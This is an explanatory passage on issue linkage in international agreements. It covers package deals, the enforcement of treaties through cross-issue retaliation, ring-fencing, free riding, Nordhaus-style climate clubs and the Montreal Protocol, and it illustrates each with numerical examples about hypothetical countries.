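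The convention later referred the question to a committee of eleven, most of whom leaned towards Morris and the small states. They drafted the electoral college, with something for each group that might object:

- Electors would meet in their own states, which spared distant states the cost of sending them to the capital.
- State legislatures would decide how to choose the electors, which left room for a popular vote.
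- Small states would have more electors than their populations warranted, and the Senate would choose the president if no candidate won a majority.

Delegates could support the Senate's role for opposite reasons. Some expected it to decide most elections, while others thought a candidate would usually win outright. The convention moved this power to the House of Representatives, voting by state, and approved the plan by nine states to two. Riker infers that Morris put the package together but has no direct record of the committee's work.

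### Why packages grow

Negotiators working by consensus have to find something for every state that would otherwise lose. Suppose Midland joins the river talks and gains a veto. The water and port package gives Upland and Lowland 3 each but leaves Midland worse off by 1. To win Midland's consent, the other two open their markets to its timber. This gives Midland 2 and reduces their own gains by 1 each. Upland and Lowland now get 2 each, and Midland gets 1.

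The timber clause may in turn hurt a fourth country that sells timber to the same buyers. If that country also has a veto, and winning its support reduces Upland's and Lowland's gains by another 1 each, each is left with a gain of 1. A third addition on the same terms would reduce their gains to zero, and a fourth would make them refuse the package.

If concessions were less burdensome, the package could include more states, but Upland and Lowland may still argue about which of them should make each concession. Countries that would lose nothing also have reason to claim a loss so that they get a clause of their own, a tactic close to hostage-taking.

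### Intense minorities and hidden clauses

Buchanan and Tullock's defence of vote trading also applies to packages. Suppose three states each want a different project, which is worth 5 to that state and costs each of the others 2. Each project would lose a separate vote by two to one, but a package of all three would give each state a net gain of 1 (5 − 4). The package reflects how much each state cares about the projects, while separate votes count only how many states are for and against each one.

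The same method can also leave every state worse off. If each project is worth only 3 to its sponsor, a package of all three leaves every state with −1, and they all reject it. Casella and Macé describe how an agenda setter could still get the projects through under majority rule, using a method from Câmara and Eguia. The setter splits each project in half and pairs halves of different projects in three bills. The bill with half of A's project and half of B's gives A and B 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 each, while C loses 2, so A and B pass it. The other two bills pass in the same way, and each state ends up with 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 = −1.

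Consensus would stop this manoeuvre, since C would block the first bill, but a drafter could still add an unpopular clause to an otherwise attractive package. If the three projects give each state a payoff of 1, the drafter could add a clause that lowers every state's payoff by 0.5. All three states would reject the clause alone but accept it as part of the package. The more the package is worth to the states, the more harmful a clause the drafter can add.

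Casella and Macé conclude that vote trading is typically inefficient. They find more promise in procedures that give each voter a fixed number of votes to spread across several decisions. A state could then put more votes on the issues it cares about without making deals. These procedures are hard to apply in treaty talks that avoid voting.

A clause that states would reject on its own may still be necessary to a package. Upland and Lowland, for example, would both refuse to open their timber markets for nothing in return. A better test is whether every state would still accept the package without the clause. If the drafter removed the timber clause, Midland would block the package, so the clause is needed for Midland's consent. If the drafter removed the clause that leaves every state 0.5 worse off, all three would still accept the package and would be better off. The test is harder to apply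 in real negotiations, because a state that wants to keep a favourable clause can claim that it would refuse the package without it.

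## Can linkage make states keep an agreement?

After Upland and Lowland sign the water and port package, either state can still break it. Upland saves 2 (in tens of millions of dollars, as before) in any year it holds back the water while the port stays open. No world authority can make it release the water, so the agreement has to be self-enforcing, meaning each state expects to do better by complying than by cheating. Linkage changes this calculation because a state can punish a breach on one issue by retaliating on another.

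### The compliance condition

Suppose a state gains g in the year it cheats. The other side then ends cooperation for good, which costs the cheater L in every later year. How heavily those losses weigh depends on the discount factor d, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value of next year's benefits relative to this year's. Seen from today, the losses add up to dL + d²L + d³L and so on, which equals d/(1 − d) × L. The state complies if

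d/(1 − d) × L ≥ g.

In *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies*, Limão (2002) uses d to combine how much a government cares about the future with how likely the relationship is to continue for another period. If a government values next year's benefits at 75 percent of this year's and sees an 80 percent chance that the relationship will last another year, d is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. Slow inspection also lowers d, because the cheater enjoys its gain for longer before punishment starts. The condition does not protect against a state that gains such a decisive advantage from one breach that later punishment cannot hurt it.

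The water and port package shows why a cross-issue punishment may be essential. If Lowland could punish a breach on water only by ending the water releases, Upland would benefit, because releasing water only costs it money. If Lowland closes the port instead, Upland loses the whole package, which is worth 3 a year. Upland saves 2 by cheating, so it complies if d is at least 0.4. Lowland would save 3 by closing the port but lose 3 a year afterwards, so it complies if d is at least 0.5.

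Cesar and de Zeeuw (1994) analysed a similar case, in which two countries value different issues and cannot cooperate without a link. Limão objects that their result depends on starting with no cooperation. Countries usually manage some cooperation on trade without a link, so adding one puts that cooperation at risk.

### Pooling two issues

Suppose Upland and Lowland also agree to limit fishing in a shared lake and to cut tariffs on each other's goods. Both countries benefit from both agreements, and the numbers in the table apply to each country. The last two columns give the later losses as valued today. These are 1.5 times the yearly loss when d is 0.6 and equal to it when d is 0.5.

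| | Gain from cheating | Loss per year afterwards | Total loss at d = 0.6 | Total loss at d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing limit | 6 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Tariff cuts | 4 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Both, linked | 10 | 8 | 12 | 8 |

At d = 0.6, the fishing limit fails on its own because a country gains 6 by cheating and loses only 3. The tariff cuts hold on their own because a country would lose 5 more than it gained by cheating. If cheating on either issue ends cooperation on both, a country that intends to cheat may as well cheat on both. It would then gain 10 and lose 12, so it complies, because the surplus of 5 on tariffs exceeds the shortfall of 3 on fishing.

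At d = 0.5, the tariff cuts would still hold on their own, because a country that broke them would gain 4 and lose 6. But the linked agreement fails, because a country that breaks both parts gains 10 and loses 8. The countries then lose tariff cuts that they could have kept in a separate treaty.

On their own, the tariff cuts hold only if d is at least 0.4, and the fishing limit holds only if d is at least 0.75. The linked agreement holds only if d is at least about 0.56. Linking therefore makes the fishing limit sustainable when d is between 0.56 and 0.75, but makes the tariff cuts unsustainable when d is between 0.4 and 0.56. It makes no difference outside those ranges.

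### How a breakdown spreads

Governments that knew d was 0.5 would leave fishing out of the package. The greater danger is that d falls after they sign. In the earlier calculation, d was 0.6 because the government saw an 80 percent chance that the relationship would last another year. If an approaching election cuts that chance to two-thirds, d drops to 0.5 and both agreements collapse, even though nothing about fishing or tariffs has changed.

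A breakdown can also spread by mistake. Fish stocks may fall because Upland has cheated or because the summer was warm, and Lowland may not know which. *Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information* (Thomas, 1998) studied the same problem for firms that fix prices in several markets. A firm's sales may drop because a rival secretly undercut it or because demand is weak. Suppose each of two markets has a one-in-four chance of a bad period even if nobody cheats, and the firms stop cooperating in any market that turns bad. Cooperation then survives in both markets with probability 9/16, in one with probability 6/16, and in neither with probability 1/16. If a bad period in either market ends cooperation in both, the chance that both survive is still 9/16, but the chance that both collapse rises to 7/16.

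Thomas treats this strategy as too simple, because firms can do better by reacting mildly when only one market looks bad and harshly when both do. A firm that cheats in one market then raises the chance of a harsh reaction from 1 in 16 to 1 in 4, since the other market must still turn bad by chance. But if bad periods occurred only one time in a hundred, cheating would raise that chance from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, and the cheater would nearly always escape a harsh reaction. This is why Thomas finds that linking the markets brings no extra profit when both have too little uncertainty.

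Linking a market in which firms can see everything to a very noisy one can even reduce profits, because false alarms in the noisy market destabilise the other. This is a reason not to write treaties that tie tariffs, which are easy to observe, to a fishing limit that inspectors can hardly check.

In the model of *Linkage Politics*, a broken bargain at home may also cause cooperation abroad to break down, and the reverse, because punishments connect games over different issues between different players. For example, if Upland's farmers accepted the tariff cuts in return for a subsidy, a government that withdraws the subsidy may lose the votes it needs to keep the tariffs low.

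### From cartels to treaties

Economists first worked out pooled enforcement for firms. *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1990) examined when firms that compete in several markets can use that contact to keep prices high. For example, an airline that undercuts a rival on one route may start a price war on every route they share. In a numerical version by Thomas, two firms can keep prices high in one market if their discount factor, d, is at least 0.5. In a second market, where the discount factor per period is d², they need a d of about 0.71. Adding the two conditions lowers the d needed to keep prices high in both markets to about 0.62.

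Bernheim and Whinston also found that linking identical, unconnected markets achieves nothing. Conconi restates the result for governments, explaining that the link increases the temptation to cheat and the punishment in the same proportion. Linking two fishing limits like the one in the table would give a combined gain from cheating of 12 and, at d = 0.6, a combined loss of 6, so both would fail, as each does alone.

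Whether states keep an agreement depends on the ratio of the gain to the yearly loss, which is 3 for the fishing limit, about 0.67 for the tariff cuts and 1.25 for the two together. When the issues are independent, the combined ratio always lies between the separate ones, so linkage can support a weak agreement only by relying on a stronger one.

Limão asks whether linkage can do more than this. In his model, two identical countries agree on tariffs and on taxes for polluting production. If the two policies are independent in a government's objectives, linkage strengthens cooperation on one but weakens it on the other. In the lake example, linkage helped the fishing limit without reducing the tariff cuts only because the example fixed the size of the cuts in advance.

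Suppose the countries could instead make deeper tariff cuts, worth 7 a year to each, with a gain from cheating of 10.5. At d = 0.6 these cuts are only just enforceable, because the loss from cheating (1.5 × 7 = 10.5) equals the gain. Adding the fishing limit would raise the gain from cheating to 16.5 but the loss to only 13.5. To keep the fishing limit, the countries would have to return to the shallower tariff cuts. Each would then get 8 a year instead of 7, but its exporters would be worse off and might oppose the link. A laboratory experiment by Phillips and Mason (1992), which Limão cites, produced the same pattern, with more cooperation in one market and less in the other.

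Linkage can support more cooperation on both issues if cheating on one reduces the gain from cheating on the other. Suppose car factories pollute both countries. A country that cheats by raising its tariff on foreign cars will build more cars at home, and the extra pollution gives it a reason to keep its pollution tax high. Cheating on both policies at once then brings less than the sum of the two separate gains. If the issues in the table interacted this way, and a double breach brought 8 instead of 10, the linked agreement would hold even at d = 0.5.

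Limão finds that linkage can create enforcement only when pollution crosses borders, governments give it a lot of weight, and industries competing with imports lack political power. A powerful car industry reverses the effect, because a government that cares mainly about the industry's profits gains more from cutting the pollution tax once the tariff has expanded production. Limão infers that linkage is unlikely to create enforcement for poor countries, which may give pollution less weight. Conconi reports a related model by Ederington in which pollution stays within each country. In that model, linked enforcement brings no benefit if a breach permanently ends cooperation.

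The economist Giancarlo Spagnolo identified another kind of interaction in *Multimarket Contact, Concavity and Collusion*, where firms value each extra dollar of profit less than the one before. Two simultaneous gains are then worth less than twice one gain, and two simultaneous losses hurt more than twice as much as one. Linking the markets always helps such firms, and may sustain cooperation in every market when it would otherwise hold in none. A government that could survive losing either the fishing limit or the tariff cuts, but not both, is in a similar position.

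Spagnolo's *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation* applies this reasoning to treaties. It finds that linkage adds enforcement power when issues are substitutes and does the opposite when they are complements. Limão seems to disagree because he uses "complements" to describe the tariffs and taxes themselves. In the case where he finds that linkage helps, progress on one issue makes progress on the other less valuable, which is what Spagnolo means by substitutes.

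Spagnolo suggests giving each issue to a different independent national agency if a government would gain more from cheating on both issues together than the sum of its gains from cheating on each alone. Separate treaties would not be enough, because one government could still break both at once. An agency responsible only for fishing would not consider the gains from breaking a tariff agreement.

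The economist Giovanni Maggi's survey of trade linkage (2016) brings these results together. According to Vaaßen's summary in *The scope of international agreements* (2022), no form of linkage is beneficial if the issues neither differ nor interact. Interaction can justify linked enforcement, and differences between the issues can justify any form of linkage, including using one agreement to get states to join another. Like Conconi, Maggi attributed the rarity of linkage mainly to the costs of negotiation.

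### Ring-fencing

Ring-fencing means keeping agreements separate, so that a failure on one issue leaves the others intact. Long, Richardson and Stähler (2019), in *Issue linkage versus Ringfencing in Trade Agreements*, offer a reason to do this that does not depend on negotiation costs. States sign agreements before they know how much they will benefit, and a linked agreement prevents them from leaving only the part that turns out badly. Using Brexit as an example, they suggest that the United Kingdom would have liked to keep free trade in goods with the European Union while dropping the free movement of labour, but the EU's rules came as a package.

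In their model, two identical countries sign agreements on two issues. Each country then learns privately whether each agreement gives it a good payoff, G, or a bad one, B, which is negative. The chance of a good payoff is q. If either country leaves an agreement, both get 0 from it. Neither can compensate the other for staying, because each could pretend that its result was bad to collect the payment.

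Suppose G is 4 and B is −2 on both issues, and q is 0.5. If the agreements are separate, each survives only if both countries get a good result, which happens a quarter of the time. Together they are worth 0.25 × (4 + 4) = 2 to each country. If the issues are linked, a country with one good and one bad result gets 4 − 2 = 2, so it stays. It leaves only if both results are bad. The linked agreement survives 56 percent of the time and is worth 2.25 to each country.

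Now suppose a bad result is worth −3. A country with mixed results still gets 1, so the linked agreement still survives 56 percent of the time. But its value falls to about 1.9, while the separate agreements are still worth 2. In both cases linkage makes the countries more likely to keep their agreement, but in this one they would be better off if they could leave part of it.

Vaaßen restates the three conditions linkage must meet to be the better choice. The first two, G₁ + B₂ > 0 and G₂ + B₁ > 0, mean that a good result on either issue outweighs a bad result on the other, where the subscripts refer to the two issues. The third is (G₁ + G₂) + (2 − q)(B₁ + B₂) > 0. A country that stays despite one bad result bears a loss, but its partner keeps any benefit from that issue. The third condition requires the partner's expected benefit to exceed that loss.

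Long and colleagues also consider results that are equally likely to take any value in a range. Linkage is then better only if the worst possible loss on an issue is no more than about 2.07 times the average gain. If the average gain is 10, for example, separate agreements are better when the worst possible loss is more than about 21. They find that linkage works best when the two issues are about equally likely to succeed. Linking an agreement that is likely to succeed with one that is unlikely to succeed too often forces countries to accept a bad result on one to keep a good result on the other. The published version, *Issue linkage versus ringfencing in international agreements* (Long, Richardson and Stähler, 2023), likewise concludes that ring-fencing is better when uncertainty is large enough.

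These calculations assume that one country's result on an issue is independent of the other's. Vaaßen's master's dissertation adds common shocks, which affect both countries in the same way. One example is the protectionist turn after Donald Trump's election in 2016, which may have made several countries less favorable to trade agreements at the same time. In the earlier case where B is −2, the linked agreement was worth 2.25 and the separate agreements 2. If the two countries get the same result on an issue 70 percent of the time instead of 50, the separate agreements are worth 2.8 and the linked agreement only 2.61, so ring-fencing becomes the better choice.

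Linkage is most useful when one country wants to leave an agreement that still benefits the other country. With common shocks, the two countries more often want to leave the same agreement, and ring-fencing lets them end it while keeping the other agreement. *Take one or more at a time?* (Stähler and Vaaßen, 2025) confirms that common shocks make ring-fencing relatively more attractive. If linkage starts with a large advantage, however, a weak common shock will reduce that advantage but not reverse it.

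The correlation between a country's own results on the linked issues also matters. If its fishing and trade results tend to be bad at the same time, linking them does little to keep it from wanting to leave. If one tends to be good when the other is bad, the link works as insurance. Long and colleagues note both effects but leave them out of their calculations.

### Would a state carry out the threat?

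The pooled condition assumes that a breach on fishing will end the tariff cuts. But Lowland would also lose 6 a year by ending them, so after a breach it may prefer to let the fishing limit lapse and keep trading. If Upland expects this, it compares a gain of 6 with a loss of 3 at d = 0.6, so it cheats.

Limão acknowledges that governments may not carry out the threat. He expects that allowing for renegotiation would reduce the cooperation they can sustain, with or without linkage, but would not change the nature of his results. The problem is more serious for the model by Long and colleagues. Vaaßen points out that if governments could agree afterwards to end only part of a linked agreement, linking the issues would have no effect. Her model rules this out because neither side can verify the other's claim that part of the agreement has turned out badly.

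An uncertain threat can still deter. Suppose Upland thinks there is a probability p that Lowland will end the tariff cuts after a breach on fishing. Upland's expected loss at d = 0.6 is then 3 + 9p, which equals its gain of 6 when p is one-third. If p is at least one-third, Upland will not break the fishing limit alone. It would still lose 12 and gain 10 by breaking both agreements, provided that Lowland always ends the tariff cuts when Upland breaches them.

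Lowland can also make the threat smaller. If it ends the fishing limit but suspends the tariff cuts for only one year, Upland loses 3 + 0.6 × 6 = 6.6, which is still more than it gains. Lowland gives up 6 once instead of every year, so the threat is easier to believe. Governments sometimes use such limited cross-issue penalties. For example, Ecuador won authorisation to ignore some of its intellectual property obligations to the European Union in retaliation for the EU's banana trade policy.

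States can also agree in advance on penalties for leaving. Kobielarz (2023), in *A Theory of International Unions with Exits*, shows that when members cannot pay each other to stay, such penalties can benefit all of them, even though the money or trade lost on exit helps nobody. Members may be reluctant to impose the penalties after a member leaves, since doing so hurts them too. Kobielarz finds that the prospect of further exits can make the threat more credible. If letting Upland leave with little penalty would encourage Midland to follow, Lowland has a reason to penalize Upland.

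Removing every incentive to leave an agreement would probably be a mistake. In the model in *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* (2018), the risk that a state will leave lowers the best initial level of cooperation, but the best agreement always leaves some chance of exit.

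## Can trade penalties or members-only benefits stop states from staying out?

Retaliation can deter a state from breaking an agreement it has signed, but a state can also avoid the agreement's costs by never signing. Free riding means enjoying what an agreement provides while staying outside it or not bearing its costs. States are most tempted to free ride when the agreement supplies a public good, such as cleaner air, because members cannot keep outsiders from enjoying it.

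### Why agreements on public goods stay small

Suppose Upland, Lowland and eight other identical countries share the same air. Each unit of pollution that any country cuts is worth 1 to all ten of them individually. Cutting x units costs a country x²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. A country acting alone cuts 1 unit, because any further cut would cost it more than it gains. Members of a treaty also count the benefits to each other, so if there are m members, each cuts m units.

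| Treaty members | Total cut by all ten | Payoff to a member | Payoff to an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | – | 9.5 |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| 4 | 22 | 14 | 21.5 |
| 5 | 30 | 17.5 | 29.5 |
| 6 | 40 | 22 | 39.5 |
| 9 | 82 | 41.5 | 81.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | – |

A member thinking of leaving compares its payoff with an outsider's payoff in a treaty with one fewer member. In a treaty of four, a member gets 14 but could get 15.5 by leaving, so it leaves. In a treaty of three, it gets 11.5 whether it stays or leaves, so the treaty can survive. Every country would be far better off in a treaty of ten, where each gets 50, but any one of them could get 81.5 by leaving.

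Economist Scott Barrett published this result in 1994, a year after Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco published a similar one. According to the review in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026), they showed that typically only two or three countries join without additional incentives.

The result depends on what the others do when a member leaves. In the example, the remaining nine keep their treaty and cut 9 units each instead of 10. If they abandoned it, the leaver's payoff would fall from 50 to 9.5, so nobody would leave. But the nine would also get only 9.5 each, instead of the 41.5 they would get by keeping the treaty, so a threat to abandon it is hard to believe.

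The result also assumes that members cut as much as is best for them jointly. Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2021), in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, show that membership can be large if members cooperate only partially. Suppose each member in the example counts the others' benefits at two-ninths of their value. All ten can then stay in the treaty, each cutting 3 units. Their total of 30 is nearly twice that of the ambitious treaty of three, but far short of 100.

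Real countries are not identical, and a large one gains more from its own cuts, but this helps only a little. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, calculates that countries acting separately would set carbon prices (what emitters pay per ton of carbon dioxide) averaging about 12 percent of the efficient level. Grabisch and colleagues also cite a model in which unequal countries form larger treaties only by including members that contribute little to the common good.

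### Reserving a benefit for members

A club good is a benefit that members can withhold from outsiders. Carraro and Siniscalco proposed tying environmental treaties to joint research. Carraro and Marchiori develop the idea further in *Endogenous strategic issue linkage in international negotiations*. Suppose the ten countries set up a joint laboratory and share its results only with those that sign the pollution treaty. A country that leaves still benefits from the cleaner air but loses access to the new technology. Access to advanced AI models could serve the same purpose.

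The research must be worth at least as much to each member as it would gain by leaving, and that gain grows quickly as more countries join. The research must be worth 1.5 to each country to keep four members, 7.5 to keep six, and 31.5 to keep all ten. That last figure is more than half of what each country gets from the pollution treaty.

Research may not provide such a large reward. Outsiders can copy some of the results, depending on how strong patent protection is. Part of the benefit also comes from members' firms using the new technology to cut costs and take customers from firms elsewhere. That advantage shrinks as more countries join and disappears once all of them are members, so the reward for joining can fall as the temptation to leave grows.

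### Would states vote for the link?

Carraro and Marchiori ask whether countries would choose to adopt such a link. They assume that the vote must be unanimous and that a country supports the link only if its worst outcome with the link is better than its best outcome without it.

Suppose the research is worth 8 to each member when six countries take part, and 2 more for each additional country, reaching 16 when all ten do. Without the link, all ten join the research club and only three sign the pollution treaty. The seven that free ride on the treaty do best, with 15.5 + 16 = 31.5 each.

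With the link, six countries join. The research is worth 8 to each of them, slightly more than the 7.5 they would gain by leaving, but not enough to attract a seventh. Each member gets 22 + 8 = 30, while each of the four outsiders gets 39.5. The worst outcome for a country with the link is 30, and the best without it is 31.5. The countries vote against the link, even though it would raise the total pollution cut from 16 units to 40.

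The link fails the vote because each research member loses 16 − 8 = 8 when the club shrinks from ten countries to six, while a free rider on the small treaty gains only 22 − 15.5 = 6.5 by joining the larger one. If the full research club had been worth 14 instead of 16, the loss would have been 6 and the link would have passed.

This voting rule is very cautious. A country that thought it equally likely to end up in any of the ten positions would expect 33.8 with the link and 30.3 without it, so it might well vote for it. Carraro and Marchiori note that majority voting would make the link easier to adopt.

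A tie-in rule goes further by requiring any agreement to cover several issues at once. Conconi and Perroni's *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations* (2001) models such a rule for countries that could otherwise sign separate agreements on trade and pollution with different partners. In some cases the rule made worldwide cooperation easier to sustain, and in others it had no effect. But it could destabilise a joint agreement that would have survived without it. The laboratory example shows a milder harm: because of the link, four countries stay out of a research club that all ten would otherwise have joined.

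### Penalising outsiders

Members can impose a trade penalty without the consent of the countries it targets. Barrett proposed in the 1990s that environmental treaties use the threat of trade sanctions to deter free riders. Nordhaus developed the idea into a climate club whose members agree on a minimum carbon price, which each can meet through a tax, tradable permits or both. Members charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members.

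Nordhaus prefers this uniform tariff to a duty on the carbon content of imports, because many emissions come from goods that countries hardly trade. The United States exports less than 1 percent of the electricity it generates, so a carbon duty would put almost no pressure on its coal plants.

He illustrates the tariff's effect with the example of the United States deciding whether to join a club of the other high-income countries, at a carbon price of $25 a ton. The figures are in billions of dollars a year.

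| | Joins | Stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of cutting emissions | −11.9 | −0.3 |
| Climate damage avoided | +10.7 | +7.3 |
| Total with no tariff | −1.2 | +7.0 |
| Effect of a 4 percent tariff | +36.7 | −15.6 |
| Total with the tariff | +35.5 | −8.6 |

The United States does better by staying out if there is no tariff, but with the tariff it gains $44.1 billion a year by joining. Most of the change comes from the $36.7 billion it gains by putting tariffs on the remaining outsiders. That gain disappears once everyone has joined, so the last country to decide has only the penalty to consider.

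Nordhaus tested 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff in a model with 15 regions. No region joined without a tariff. When he started the model with the countries that had accepted binding limits under the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty without trade penalties, cooperation collapsed in every simulation.

| Carbon price per ton | Cut in emissions if all join | Effect of the tariff |
|---|---|---|
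| $12.50 | 9% | 2 to 3% is enough for full participation |
| $25 | 18% | 2 to 3% is enough for full participation |
| $50 | 36% | 5% achieves over 90% of the possible gains |
| $100 | 72% | Even 10% does not bring in every region |

The club struggles to attract members at high carbon prices because joining costs more while the tariff on outsiders stays the same. If a ton of carbon dioxide does $25 of damage worldwide, a country that suffers a tenth of that damage would charge $2.50 on its own and have to add $22.50 to join. If the damage is $100, it would charge $10 and have to add $90. The cost of cutting emissions also rises faster than the carbon price, since countries make the cheapest cuts first.

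Nordhaus (2021), in *Dynamic climate clubs*, extended the model to many periods and added technological change. He found that neither trade penalties nor rapid progress in clean technology would produce deep cuts alone, because cuts would remain too expensive without the technology and states would still have an incentive to free ride without the penalties. Together, the two could meet international climate goals. A club's prospects therefore depend partly on research that makes membership cheaper, whether or not the club shares the results with non-members.

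### A test with retaliation

In the 2015 model, outsiders never retaliate. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change*, let outsiders respond with whatever trade taxes serve them best. They used 2014 data on 18 industries and 19 countries and regions. In their model, a founding group moves first, and the others then decide whether to join. For each founding group, they looked for the highest carbon price at which every country would still join.

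| Founding members | Highest carbon price per ton | Cut in global emissions |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | $36 | 13.4% |
| European Union and United States | $53 | 18.6% |
| European Union, United States and China | $89 | 28.0% |

With the largest founding group, the club achieves about two-thirds of the 41 percent cut that globally optimal carbon prices would bring. When the European Union and the United States start the club, close trading partners such as Canada and Turkey join early. Each new member makes the penalty for staying out harsher, until every country has joined, including India and Australia in the last round, and none pays the penalties.

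Farrokhi and Lashkaripour also modeled border taxes used only to tax the carbon in imports, with no exemption for countries that price carbon themselves. These taxes closed only 3.4 percent of the gap between the emissions cuts governments would make separately and the best joint outcome. A foreign firm has little reason to cut its emissions if the tax depends on its industry's average, and the tax doesn't apply to goods that never cross a border. Most of the benefit of trade policy in this model therefore comes from the threat of penalties for staying out.

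Their penalties are heavier than those in the 2015 model, with a median of about 17 percent before any adjustment for carbon. Their results thus show that a club can survive retaliation if it is large enough and threatens high enough tariffs, but not that a club with a 2 percent tariff would survive. Both models assume that governments pursue national economic welfare, so they leave out voters who would rather bear a trade war than give in to foreign pressure.

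*Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) uses another simulation to compare penalties with members-only benefits such as shared technology and lower tariffs. Both sustained coalitions of similar size, but benefits left countries better off overall, while penalties cut emissions more. Part of this difference may come from the model's design, in which membership makes production more valuable and production causes emissions. A benefit that made only clean production more valuable might cut emissions more.

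### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol combined trade penalties with payments to members. Governments signed it in 1987 to cut chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), refrigerator and spray-can chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet radiation. Members had to ban imports of CFCs from non-members from 1990 and exports to them from 1993. They later banned imports of some products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. A non-member could escape these restrictions by showing that it met the treaty's limits.

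The Montreal Protocol let developing countries that used few CFCs delay their cuts by ten years. In 1990 its members also agreed on a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs of complying. The fund started with 160 million dollars for three years and could grow by up to 80 million if more countries joined the protocol, chiefly China and India. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every member state of the United Nations had ratified the protocol.

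The timing suggests that the fund persuaded China and India. Both stayed out when the treaty offered only a delay and the prospect of trade restrictions, and both joined soon after other governments agreed to pay. They could also make CFCs for large home markets, so the trade bans threatened them less than they threatened a small country with no CFC plants. But the bans were beginning to take effect in the same years, so the timing is not conclusive.

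The fund cannot explain why rich countries joined, since they paid for it. Many of them had good reasons to cut CFCs anyway. The United States expected fewer skin cancers even if it acted alone, and the few companies that made CFCs could develop substitutes. Countries were therefore less tempted to free ride than they are with carbon dioxide.

Barrett's later work, which Nordhaus cites, gives more weight to penalties. Barrett reviewed existing treaties and found that very few of those on global public goods made countries do much more than they would have done anyway. Those few included penalties in areas outside the treaty's subject. The Montreal Protocol fits that pattern, but the pattern doesn't show how much of the protocol's effect came from its bans and how much from its fund.

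The bans and the fund probably reinforced each other. Suppose phasing out CFCs costs a developing country 10, and staying out would cost it 6 in lost trade. It would stay out unless a fund paid it to join. The fund would have to pay 10 without the bans, but only 4 with them. A country that accepts 4 is still worse off by 6 than if there had been no treaty, unless protecting the ozone layer is worth at least 6 to it. A fund that covers the full cost avoids this unfair loss, and the bans then discourage countries from holding out for more.

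The fund was probably decisive for large developing countries. The bans probably mattered more to small countries that depended on imported CFCs and to exporters of products made with them. Nearly every developing country that joined after 1990 faced both, so we cannot cleanly separate their effects.

Economists disagree about whether payments stabilise a treaty. In a model by Dutta and Mateen (2025), at most three countries join without payments. Half the countries join if members can pay non-members, and all may join if non-members can also pay. Nordhaus leaves payments out of his club because members might never settle how to divide the gains. Suppose three regions share a gain of 300 equally, but any two can change the division. Two may take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can then offer one of them more than 110, and the division can keep changing in this way. The Montreal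 fund left countries less to argue over because it based payments on each country's extra costs and contributions on the scale the United Nations uses for its own budget.

### Retaliation, trade law and cost

A climate club cannot easily copy the Montreal Protocol's trade bans. The bans covered a few chemicals and the products containing them, whereas producing almost any traded good emits some carbon dioxide. A tariff on all imports puts more pressure on outsiders, but it also gives them more reason to retaliate and is harder to defend under trade law.

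Retaliation is most dangerous to a club when the club is small. If Upland alone put a tariff on the nine other countries in the earlier example, they could all answer with tariffs of their own, and Upland would lose far more trade than any of them. A club of nine would have the advantage over a single outsider. The club is therefore weakest when it is trying to attract its first members, which is probably why the founding members matter so much in the results of Farrokhi and Lashkaripour.

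Nordhaus accepts that his uniform tariff appears to conflict with existing trade treaties, so he proposes amending trade law to allow the tariff and forbid retaliation. But countries that expect to pay the tariff could block the amendment under the WTO's consensus rule. They might still agree, because he finds that every region would prefer a club with penalties and modest carbon prices to no club. Even countries that stay out would gain more from lower emissions than they lose from a low tariff. At higher carbon prices and tariffs, some regions lose, notably South Africa and the region he calls Eurasia, which both emit a lot of carbon for the size of their economies.

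Other proposals try to work within the existing system. Farrokhi, Lashkaripour and Taheri (2025), in *A Framework for Integrating Climate Goals into Trade Agreements*, suggest making market access under existing trade agreements depend on carbon pricing. *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026) uses the Montreal Protocol as its institutional model. It proposes a uniform tariff for its carbon dioxide club but not for similar clubs covering methane and nitrous oxide.

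A small tariff need not hurt the country imposing it, as penalties usually do. If the tariff leads a large importer to buy less, foreign sellers may have to lower their prices, and the importer also collects the tariff revenue. In the 2015 model, the United States would gain 23 billion dollars a year as the only member of a club with a 2 percent tariff. It would gain less, and might lose, if its trading partners retaliated. A small country gains little even without retaliation, because its purchases barely affect world prices.

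Tariffs on non-members can also give members a reason to keep other countries out, since members lose tariff income as more countries join. Members might then set conditions that poorer countries cannot meet, and use the treaty as an excuse to protect their own industries. The club therefore needs to admit any country that meets the carbon price. Nordhaus would exempt the poorest countries from this obligation until they reach middle income. He also warns that governments should tie a climate treaty to trade only if the benefits justify the danger to the trading system.

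## Does linkage raise the chance of agreement in practice?

In theory, linking two issues can make a deal possible when neither issue allows one alone. Testing this on real negotiations is hard, partly because governments keep better records of the treaties they sign than of talks that fail. For example, researchers who found ten alliance treaties with trade clauses in an archive could not tell from those treaties whether governments had offered such clauses in ten negotiations and always succeeded, or in forty negotiations and usually failed.

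Negotiators also choose when to link issues. Suppose Upland and Lowland settle 80 percent of their easy disputes without a link. They would settle 20 percent of their hard disputes without a link and 50 percent with one. If they link issues in every hard dispute and no easy one, a researcher will find that linked talks succeed 50 percent of the time and unlinked talks 80 percent. Linkage will seem to make agreement less likely, although it raises the chance of settling a hard dispute by 30 percentage points.

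The 1902 alliance between Britain and Japan fits this pattern. Musgrave, re-examining a case study by the political scientist Christina Davis, argues that the two governments did not link trade and security in the early years because either interest alone gave them reason to ally. They linked the issues only between 1907 and 1911, when they had begun to clash over tariffs and East Asian markets.

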